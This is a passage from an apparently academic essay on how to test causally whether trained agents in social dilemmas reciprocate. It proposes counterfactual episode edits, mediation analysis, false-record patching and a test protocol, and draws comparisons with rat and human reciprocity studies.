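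The agent must also be able to see what the partner is doing. In Hughes and colleagues' version, each agent sees only a 15-by-15 area around itself. It can learn about cleaning outside that area only from the consequences, so changing cleaning that the agent didn't see cannot show whether it responds to the act itself.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained four "imitators" in Clean Up, giving them extra reward for matching how often another agent, the "innovator", had recently removed waste. They then trained a second network to predict every agent's actions from recordings of play, and used the strength of its internal links between agents as a measure of influence. The link from the innovator to the imitators had a strength of 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for other pairs. When the imitators had to learn for themselves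 which actions helped others, the figures were 0.35 and about 0.2.

These links are predictive, and the researchers did not edit the environment to test them. The prediction network received the positions of waste and apples as well as those of the agents, which makes confusion between them less likely but still possible. An imitator that cleaned whenever apples became plentiful would also tend to clean after the innovator did. An experimenter could distinguish this from a response to the innovator by removing the waste while keeping the innovator idle at the river.

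### Keeping the rest of the episode the same

An edited episode should differ from the original only because of the edit, but chance also affects both. The agent chooses its actions at random, and in Clean Up the apples appear at random. In a program, a starting value called a seed determines these random draws. Déletang and colleagues made the seed an explicit input to their simulator, so they could rewind an episode, change one thing and run it forward again.

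Sharing random numbers between the two runs can greatly reduce the computing needed. Suppose an edit raises an agent's probability of contributing from 0.50 to 0.53, and the experimenter records only its actions. With separate random numbers, the difference between the two runs has a variance of about 0.50. With a shared number, the action changes only if that number falls between 0.50 and 0.53, so the variance is about 0.03. The experimenter then needs only about one seventeenth as many pairs of runs for the same precision.

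Using the same seed does not guarantee this benefit. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that once one run uses a random number that the other does not, every later draw can differ. Suppose the river game draws a number for each bare patch of orchard in turn. If a patch that was bare in the original run still holds an apple in the edited run, it needs no draw, and the next bare patch gets its number. From then on, apples appear in different places for reasons unrelated to the partner. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) solves this by tying each random number to an event instead of to its place in the list. The number for patch 12 at step 40 is then the same in both runs, whatever happened before.

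The runs also differ in Agent B's own recent moves, because it contributes less after the partner stops contributing. This matters if an agent's past moves influence its next one. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five language models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and found that the models' choices generally depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's.

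An extreme case is an agent that copies its partner's first move and then always repeats its own previous move. If the experimenter changes the partner's first four moves from refusals to contributions, the agent's probability of contributing in the fifth round rises from 0 to 1. The agent ignores every partner move after the first, yet its slope of 1 is the same as that of a perfect reciprocator. The experimenter can reveal this by forcing the agent to contribute in the first four rounds of both runs. The agent then contributes in the fifth round of both, and the slope is 0.

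Agents can also use their surroundings as memory. In another of Déletang and colleagues' mazes, a cue at the start showed which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory turned the correct way at least 97 per cent of the time, because it walked along a different wall for each cue. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it turned correctly at most 11 per cent of the time, while an agent with a recurrent memory still did so more than 99 per cent of the time. In a social game, an agent's position could carry information about its partner in the same way, so the experimenter may need to match positions as well as moves.

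Forcing the agent's moves can put it in situations it would almost never reach by itself. Agent B, for example, would contribute four times in a row with a partner who never gives about once in 5,000 attempts. A trained network may behave strangely after such a history, just as it may after an unnatural edit to its hidden state. It is better to force a sequence that is reasonably likely in both runs. For B, a given sequence of two contributions and two refusals has a 1.1 per cent chance whether the partner's record is full or empty.

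Forcing the agent's moves also removes any effect of the partner's generosity that works through those moves, which the experimenter may want to measure. For example, the generosity might make an agent contribute once, and contributing might then become a habit. An experimenter should therefore report the slope both with the agent's moves free and with them fixed. Each edited run should also start from a fresh copy of the agent, because recurrent agents can remember earlier edits. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would work poorly for repeated edits to such agents.

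### Agents that respond to their own rewards

Agent C has a real counterpart in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), whose agents decide whether to cooperate from their own past rewards alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer first used reinforcement learning to train a selfish policy and a cooperative policy, which maximises the two players' combined reward. The finished agent keeps a running total of its own reward, and plays the cooperative policy if the total is above a threshold and the selfish policy otherwise. The threshold comes from simulated games and lies between what a cooperator earns with another cooperator and what it earns with a defector.

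The rule makes sense when an agent cannot see its partner. In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point and mature fish 3, and fish mature as they swim across. A cooperative agent leaves the young fish for its partner, but neither agent can see what the other catches. The reward-based agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

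Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared these agents with an earlier one that is more like Agent B because it judges the partner's actions. The earlier agent estimates how much the partner stands to gain from each uncooperative move and retaliates when the total becomes too large. They tested the agents in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. In a "risky" variant, the other player loses 20 points with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is the same.

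| Measure | Reward-based agent | Action-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, ordinary Pong | −4.6 | −5.2 |
| Safety, risky Pong | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating, ordinary Pong | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating, risky Pong | −5.7 | 2.5 |

Safety is the agent's score against a defector minus what a defector would score in its place, so a large negative number means defectors can exploit the agent. The two designs did about equally well in ordinary Pong, where harmful actions and losses coincide. In the risky version, most harmful actions cause no loss, and the reward-based agent reacted slowly, so its partner did better by defecting.

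This experiment weakens the link between actions and payoffs, but the decisive edit would break it. That edit is unnecessary here because the programmers wrote the agent's rule themselves, so we already know that the reward-based agent would continue to cooperate if the partner kept scoring and the experimenter refunded every loss. Because the rule was written rather than learned, the study shows that such an agent can work well, but not that training by reward alone would produce one.

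People may be somewhat like Agent C. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a 2009 experiment in which one person divided money by choosing between two dice, one likely to give an even split and the other an unfair one. Recipients responded largely to how the die fell rather than to which die the other person had chosen. An agent that responds to outcomes may therefore resemble human reciprocity more closely than the strict definition suggests, although it still does not respond to what its partner did.

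### Changing the training and testing the result

An experimenter can change the partner while an agent is learning or after its weights are fixed, and the two kinds of experiment test different things. Weis and colleagues did both in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1 and mutual defection gave 0. If only one player defected, the defector gained 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Half the training episodes were against another learner and half were against a scripted player. The scripted player's probabilities of cooperating were chosen at random, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With this mixture, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

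Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agent at the start of each episode which scripted strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In the other, they removed the scripted players, so each agent trained only against another learner. The researchers conclude that agents learn to cooperate because they have to work out what kind of partner they are facing.

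The results support this conclusion about training, although for one of the two types of agent, removing the scripted players also changed the pretraining data. The other type, which had no pretraining, also defected. But each change to the training produced a new agent with different weights, so the new agents' defection does not show what the original, cooperative agents were responding to.

In a similar example, Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean the river alongside imitators, then continued training several copies of it together without any imitators. The copies soon cleaned much less. The imitators had evidently given the innovator a reason to clean, but because the decline came from further learning, it does not show whether the original innovator would have reacted to a change in its partners within a single episode.

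Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against scripted players, then tested it against particular strategies with its weights fixed. Within an episode, it shifted to the best response to the strategy it faced. Since the agent was not learning during the test, this change must have come from its memory of the game so far. The test does not show which part of that memory mattered, because the agent received both the moves and the rewards, and in this game each reward identifies both players' moves. Weis and colleagues did not report a version that changed the moves while holding the rewards fixed.

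Playing the best response is also different from reciprocating. The best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect, and the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. After four rounds of mutual cooperation, these two partners have identical records. The agent can tell them apart only if it has defected, because tit-for-tat would then defect in the next round. An agent that plays the best response could therefore have a positive slope after one sequence of its own moves and a slope near zero after another, so an experimenter should measure the slope for several sequences.

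### Recording the whole response

In the strategy method, economists ask people to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so they can learn how a person would respond to many different partners without staging an encounter with each one. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used this method with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, and each token in the project paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens. Each student filled in a table with the amount they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the table determined the real contribution, so any entry could cost the student money.

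Half the students generally gave more when the others gave more, and four of them matched the average exactly. Thirteen gave nothing in every case. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less. The students knew that they would play only once, so those who gave more when the others did could not have been trying to win repayment later.

The reciprocity slope is not enough by itself, because some agents behave like the six students whose contributions rose and then fell. An agent that contributes with probability 0.12 when z is 0, 0.88 when z is 0.5 and 0.12 when z is 1 has a slope of 0, although it responds strongly to its partner. Experimenters should plot the response at every value of z instead of comparing only the two ends.

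The students' tables do not distinguish Agent B from Agent C, because other people's contributions also raised the student's own income. The student earned 24 more tokens when the others' average contribution rose from 0 to 20. With a trained policy, the experimenter can apply the method more completely, restarting the policy as often as necessary and controlling the payoffs separately from the partner's moves. Over four rounds there are 16 possible sequences of the partner's moves, 16 of the agent's own moves and 16 of units delivered or withheld. These give 4,096 combinations, few enough to test them all.

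## What would count as causal evidence of reciprocity

Even with a complete table of what an agent does after every history, researchers still have to decide which patterns count as reciprocity. Biologists have argued about this question in animals for decades. *Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019) defines reciprocal interactions as exchanges of goods or services that depend on each other. In direct reciprocity, an individual helps those who have helped it. In indirect reciprocity, it helps those who have helped others. In generalised reciprocity, help from anyone makes it more willing to help whoever it meets next.

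The contribution record z describes one partner, so an agent that reciprocates based on z is showing direct reciprocity. Several other behaviours can look the same, and a good test has to rule out each of them.

### Behaviour that only looks like reciprocity

An agent that appears to reciprocate may only be tracking its own gains. We can rule this out only if the reciprocity slope stays positive while the experimenter holds payoffs and resources fixed. Agent B's slope stays positive under these conditions, but Agent C's does not.

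Field biologists face a related problem called pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal helps a neighbour because it benefits from the neighbour's presence, whether or not the neighbour chooses to help in return. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a study of superb starlings, calls this explanation difficult to reject because many indirect benefits are possible. Laboratory experiments can make it easier to reject. In one described by Schweinfurth and Call, rats that had received food refused to return the favour to a rat that had been present but had not provided the food. A simulator also allows the opposite intervention, in which the partner gives but the recipient gets nothing.

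An agent may also have a one-way trigger: it contributes until its partner first refuses, then never contributes again. If each test starts a new episode, this agent contributes after its partner's four contributions and refuses after its partner's four refusals, so its slope is 1. The experimenter can expose the trigger by having the partner contribute for four rounds, refuse for four and contribute for four more, with payoffs fixed throughout. Agent B's probability of contributing goes from 0.88 to 0.12 and back to 0.88, but the triggered agent never resumes contributing.

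An agent that resumes cooperating has not shown reciprocity unless payoffs are held fixed. Peysakhovich and Lerer's reward-based agents return to cooperation once their average reward recovers, and a partner can speed this up by giving them extra payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". The same payoff from a stranger would have the same effect.

Another possibility is that being helped puts an animal in a general mood to help. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, trained rats to pull a stick that produced food for a partner. The rats pulled more often for an unknown partner if other rats had helped them first. In *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, dogs pulled more for a partner that had helped them than for one that had not, which looks like direct reciprocity. But dogs that had been helped pulled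 about as often for a different dog as for the one that had helped them.

Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, used a design that separates the two explanations. Each rat met four partners, each either helpful or unhelpful, on four consecutive days. On the fifth day the rat could give food to one of the four. The amount it gave closely matched the amount that partner had given.

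Two-player games cannot reveal the difference. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses only such games so that any defection must have come from the one opponent. To run Kettler et al.'s test on a policy, an experimenter needs at least two partners and an observation that identifies the current one. The agent might play four rounds with partner P, four with partner Q, and then meet P again. A direct reciprocator should respond to P's earlier moves and ignore Q's.

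Agent B fails this test because it has only four record entries, which hold Q's moves by the time P returns. If Q was generous, B contributes to P 88 per cent of the time even if P gave nothing. Agent B therefore shows generalised reciprocity. An agent needs a separate record for each partner to pass. Agent E, another invented agent, has four entries for each partner, and its log-odds of contributing are −2 + 4z, where z is the record of its current partner. With only one partner, E behaves exactly like B, so a two-player game would not reveal the difference.

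The two-partner test also rules out a convention, such as contributing because most players in the episode do. Under such a convention, Q's moves would matter as well as P's. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) includes the reverse test. It disables direct reciprocity and checks whether agents still discriminate between opponents at about the same rate, which would show that their cooperation depends on reputation.

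Finally, agents that train together can adapt to each other's particular habits. An agent might respond to contributions only when their timing matches that of its training partner's. To exclude this, the experimenter should test the agent with partners whose strategies were absent from training. Claims about the training method also require several agents trained from different random seeds, because one successful agent doesn't show that the method reliably produces agents that reciprocate. If all ten agents pass, we can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of training runs would produce an agent that passes. If there are only five agents and all pass, the figure is 55 per cent.

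### How much of the effect passes through the probed direction

These conditions all concern behaviour. Mediation analysis connects that behaviour to what a probe has found by separating the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organises its survey of interpretability research around this method.

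The experimenter runs two matched episodes, one in which the partner never contributed and one edited so that it always did. Let p(r, s) be the agent's probability of contributing. Here r is 0 in the original episode and 1 in the edited one, and s shows which episode supplies the value along the probed direction. In ordinary running, r and s are equal. Patching makes them differ. Then

total effect = p(1, 1) − p(0, 0)

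direct effect = p(1, 0) − p(0, 0)

mediated effect = total effect − direct effect

The direct effect is the edit's effect when the experimenter holds the probed direction at its old value. Suppose the edit raises an agent's probability of contributing from 0.10 to 0.70, a total effect of 0.60. With the probed direction held fixed, the probability rises only to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. The remaining 0.45, three quarters of the total, is the mediated effect, which passes through the probed direction.

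The experimenter should hold the direction at its old value in every round of the edit, because otherwise the network may copy the record elsewhere before it chooses. Holding random directions instead, with changes of the same size, should leave the effect close to 0.60.

The subtraction gives a clear answer only when the routes add up. An experimenter can also measure the probed route on its own, by leaving the episode unedited and patching in only the new value along the direction:

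indirect effect = p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proves that the total effect equals the direct effect plus this indirect effect in linear models, but not in general. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) adds that the equality also requires the cause and the mediator not to interact. The probability of contributing is usually a nonlinear function of the hidden state, so the two effects usually don't add up to the total effect.

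Suppose each route in the example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of contributing. The other routes triple the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, and the probed direction then multiplies them by seven, to 7:3. By itself, the probed direction raises the odds from 1:9 to 7:9, a probability of 0.44. The indirect effect is then 0.34, or 56 per cent of the total, instead of 75 per cent. Measured in log-odds, the share is 64 per cent. All three percentages are correct but measure slightly different things, so an experimenter should report the four probabilities as well as any percentage.

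Stronger interactions can make the percentages meaningless. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If doctors keep the aspirin at zero, its level without treatment, the treatment has no effect, even though the cure needs both. An agent with two copies of its partner's record can behave the same way. If its log-odds depend on the smaller copy, holding either one at 0 removes the whole effect, so each copy appears to carry 100 per cent of it. If they depend on the larger copy, as in the agent that stores both z and m, each appears to carry none. The experimenter can detect both cases by holding each copy alone and then both together.

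Networks can also compensate for a missing component during the experiment. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer of a language model caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that perfect compensation would make it unclear whether the missing component was irrelevant or important but replaced. A small mediated effect is therefore weaker evidence against causal use than a large one is for it.

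The result also depends on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares replacing activity with zero and with an average, and treats them as different doses of the same intervention. In mediation analysis, the replacement is the old value from the matched episode, so the dose is exactly the change that the partner's behaviour produced.

### Giving an agent a false record

The mediation test checks whether the effect of real events passes through the probed direction. The false-record test changes the direction while keeping the events fixed. The experimenter patches an empty record into an episode with a generous partner. An agent that reciprocates based on that record should then mistreat the partner, as Agents B and E do. A damaging edit could also make an agent contribute less, so the experimenter should also check that a false full record makes the agent generous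 to a free-rider.

This test has a philosophical counterpart in Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

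Harding proposes experimental tests for whether a model's activations carry information about a property, whether the model uses that information, and whether the activations misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test for use, an experimenter reduces the information about the property available to every plausible probe, leaves other properties roughly unchanged, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. An activation misrepresents the property if correcting it improves the output. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

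In the donation game, the result of this test depends on how "better" is measured. If the partner is scripted to always contribute, a false empty record raises Agent B's reward by 0.76 per round, because it keeps B from making contributions that bring nothing back. Correcting the record would lower the reward, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the record had been accurate. With a tit-for-tat partner, each refusal saves the agent 1 unit but loses it 3 in the next round. A single choice based on the false record then lowers B's total reward by about 1.5 units on average, not counting any further effects, and correcting the record helps. The experimenter should therefore use responsive partners for this test, or score the agent by how well its contributions match its partner's record.

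Harding also points out that copying activations from another input assumes that the network represented that input correctly. Experimenters should check that the donor activations correctly encode the partner's past behavior before patching them in. If they don't, a policy that does reciprocate could appear not to respond to that behavior.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the requirements that a representation carry information and play a causal role, but rejects the requirement that it be able to misrepresent, because whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it. For example, a traveller who reads a good map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who never leaves the highways can use a map that is wrong about everything else.

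The reversed version of Agent B, with log-odds of 2 − 4z, still uses its record, but a false empty record makes it more generous to a generous partner. To test only whether an agent uses its record, an experimenter should accept a consistent change in either direction. Reciprocity requires the agent to give less when the false record is empty and more when it is full.

Agent C also passes the false-record test, because the edit changes its record of units received. What counts as a natural error in C is less clear. If a partner contributes but the units are lost, C stores a 0, which could be a false record of the partner's move or an accurate record of the units. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates it with a state that represents dogs but that a horse can trigger in poor light. The problem is to explain what makes the state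 about dogs.

Harding accepts that when two properties always go together in training, there may be no answer to which one a model represents. This is the case for Agent C in ordinary play, where the units it receives always match its partner's moves. Editing the environment so that they no longer match gives a reason to choose the units received, because C's entries still follow them.

### Reciprocity that pays and reciprocity that persists

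An agent that passes all of these tests may reciprocate only because doing so increases its reward. Researchers who want to know whether it still reciprocates when doing so cannot increase its reward can find out in two ways.

One test is to pair the agent with partners who never respond to it. Contributing to them brings nothing back, but the agent has to discover this by varying its own moves and seeing that the partner's moves don't change. A positive slope in the first few rounds may mean only that the agent hasn't learned this yet, so the experimenter should run long episodes and check whether the slope shrinks. Agents B and E keep a slope of 0.76 indefinitely, while an agent that contributes only to win repayment should gradually stop contributing.

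The other is a known last round, in which nobody can repay a contribution. The agent's observation must include a countdown during training as well as testing, so that the agent can learn what it means. A strategic version of Agent E could have log-odds of −2 + 4z until the last round, giving a slope of 0.76, and −2 in the last round, giving a slope of 0.

Persistence may also occur because training puts too little pressure on the last-round choice to change it. In a game of 100 rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player about 200 units, and a needless contribution in the last round lowers the contributor's payoff by only 1. To rule this out, the experimenter could train agents on much shorter games, where the last round makes up a larger share of the reward, and check whether the slope at the end remains. If it does, the agent has a stable disposition to reciprocate, but the test does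 not explain where the disposition came from.

*SODE* (2026) uses a similar contrast with language models. Each model plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a public reputation score from −5 to +5. The prompt describes the model's action as visible to future opponents in half of the 1,000 test trials and as anonymous in the other half. If a model still cooperates more with reputable opponents when its action is anonymous, it is not doing so to protect its own reputation. This tests indirect reciprocity, but the same manipulation would also work with a record of how the opponent had treated the model itself.

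Strategic reciprocity still counts as reciprocity under Schweinfurth and Call's definition because the agent's help depends on its partner's help. The tests in this group therefore distinguish kinds of reciprocity, and an agent can fail them and still meet the standard for reciprocity.

### A protocol with known answers

Trained networks are hard to interpret, so a researcher should first run every test on hand-coded agents for which the correct results are known. If Agent E fails a test of reciprocity, or if Agent C appears to have a slope when payoffs are fixed, the experiment is flawed.

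1. Choose the partners, the number of training seeds and the thresholds for success before seeing any results.
2. Build Agents A, B, C and E as recurrent networks with 128 entries in the hidden state. Rotate each hidden state at random, and adjust the weights to compensate. This spreads the record over many entries without changing the agent's behaviour, so the probing and patching code has to find it as it would in a trained network.
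3. Train at least ten agents from different seeds, with varied and responsive partners, labels that identify the partners and a visible countdown. Keep some partner strategies out of training. Then freeze the weights.
4. Edit the partner's moves while fixing the agent's own moves and payoffs, and show a blank screen before the choice. Measure the response at all five values of z, with payoffs first kept full and then kept empty. The network's output gives the probability of contributing directly, so there is no need to estimate it from sampled actions.
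5. Reverse the partner's behaviour twice within an episode. Then repeat the edits with two partners in turn, and again with the strategies kept out of training.
6. Fit a probe for z, with the usual baselines, on episodes in which the partner's moves, the units received and the round number vary independently.
7. Repeat step 4 with the probed direction held at its old value, and then with only that direction patched. Include random directions, and search for other copies of the record.
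8. Give the agent false records, both empty and full.
9. Measure the slope with unresponsive partners in long episodes and in a known last round.

The table shows what the invented agents should do. In the two-partner test, the agent has just spent four rounds with another partner. For the false record, the experimenter uses a probe from ordinary play.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent E |
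|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with payoffs fixed | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Probability after contributions, then refusals, then contributions, with payoffs kept full | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.88 |
| Two partners: effect of the current partner's record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Two partners: effect of the other partner's record | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope with unseen partners, payoffs fixed | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
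| Share of the slope that passes through the record | No slope | 100% | No slope | 100% |
| Probability before and after a false empty record | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Slope with unresponsive partners, payoffs fixed | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Slope in a known last round, payoffs fixed | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

Only Agent E passes every test. Agent C passes the false-record test only because the probe comes from ordinary play. The probe from step 6 would not work on C, because the units would no longer reveal what the partner did. The table has no row for training seeds because nobody trained these agents.

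### Whether behaviour is enough

Most rows of the table require no access to the network, and some researchers would ask for no further evidence. Schweinfurth and Call's definition makes no assumption about what goes on inside the individual, and it even covers an exchange between plants and fungi in which neither side processes information. Other biologists reserve the word "reciprocity" for animals that can calculate costs and benefits, and many of them conclude that it hardly exists outside humans. Schweinfurth and Call reply that people rarely repay favours by calculation either, so the stricter definition would exclude most human reciprocity outside business.

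One reason to look inside an agent is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A look-up table with 16 rows, one for each sequence of a partner's last four moves, could reproduce Agent B's choices exactly. Yetman argues that such tables usually fail on cases they do not list, and describes a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. After researchers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games were still legal.

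A researcher could do the same with reciprocity by leaving some of the 16 sequences out of training. If the agent treats an unfamiliar sequence with three contributions like the familiar ones, it has probably learned something more general than a list. Behavioural tests like this one can therefore reveal more about the mechanism than the look-up table example suggests.

A recurrent policy carries information from earlier rounds only through its hidden state. A positive slope when the current observation is matched therefore proves that the agent uses some internal trace of what its partner did, so behaviour is enough to establish that the agent reciprocates.

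Anyone who wants to monitor an agent's treatment of its partners by reading the probed direction, or to change that treatment by editing the direction, also needs the mediation and false-record tests. Without them, there is not enough evidence that the probe has found the trace the agent uses. This fits the view of Baker and colleagues that neuroscience has room for many notions of representation, and that asking which one is real therefore matters much less.

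### How close existing studies come

No published study of a policy trained by reward appears to meet the whole standard, or even to combine a slope measured at fixed payoffs with an edit to the agent's memory of its partner. Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma agents come closest on behaviour. They adapt to varied, unlabelled partners with their weights frozen, and the main results hold across ten seeds. However, the study did not separate moves from payoffs or edit the agents' memory.

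Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen agents also adapt to unseen partners, but they share a reward with those partners, and the study did not edit the agents' memory. Grupen's thesis overwrote social variables in agents playing a social dilemma, but those agents had no memory and so could not have reciprocated past contributions.

Norway rats have passed more of the behavioural tests than any trained policy. According to Schweinfurth and Call, rats give more food to partners who have helped them than to those who have not, even after delays of up to six days. They do not repay a partner for food it did not provide, and Kettler et al. showed that they can distinguish between four partners. They also seem to rely on their latest encounter with a partner, which suggests that they would respond to a change in either direction. However, different rats passed these tests in different experiments,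 and none of the experiments gave a rat a false memory of its partner.

### Motives, care and fairness

According to Schweinfurth and Call, Trivers suggested that sympathy, gratitude, guilt and trust may guide human reciprocity. Agent E passes every test with a few stored numbers and one line of arithmetic, so passing cannot be evidence of any of these feelings. A trained agent might have a richer mechanism, but finding it would require different experiments.

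An agent that cared about its partner would have no reason to contribute if contributing did the partner no good. If an experimenter changed the game so that contributing still reduced the agent's payoff by 1 but gave the partner nothing, and showed this clearly to the agent, Agent E would still contribute 88 per cent of the time to a partner with a full record. Rats adjust their help to their partner's need, and an experimenter could test a policy in the same way by varying the benefit to the partner while keeping the partner's record fixed.

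Reciprocity can also be unfair. An extortioner, like those that Weis and colleagues trained, can respond reliably to what its partner does and still leave the partner worse off. Fairness may also depend on intentions, which Peysakhovich and Lerer think agents need to consider alongside consequences. If a fault prevents a willing partner from contributing for four rounds, Agent E treats the partner like a free-rider, because z is 0 in both cases.
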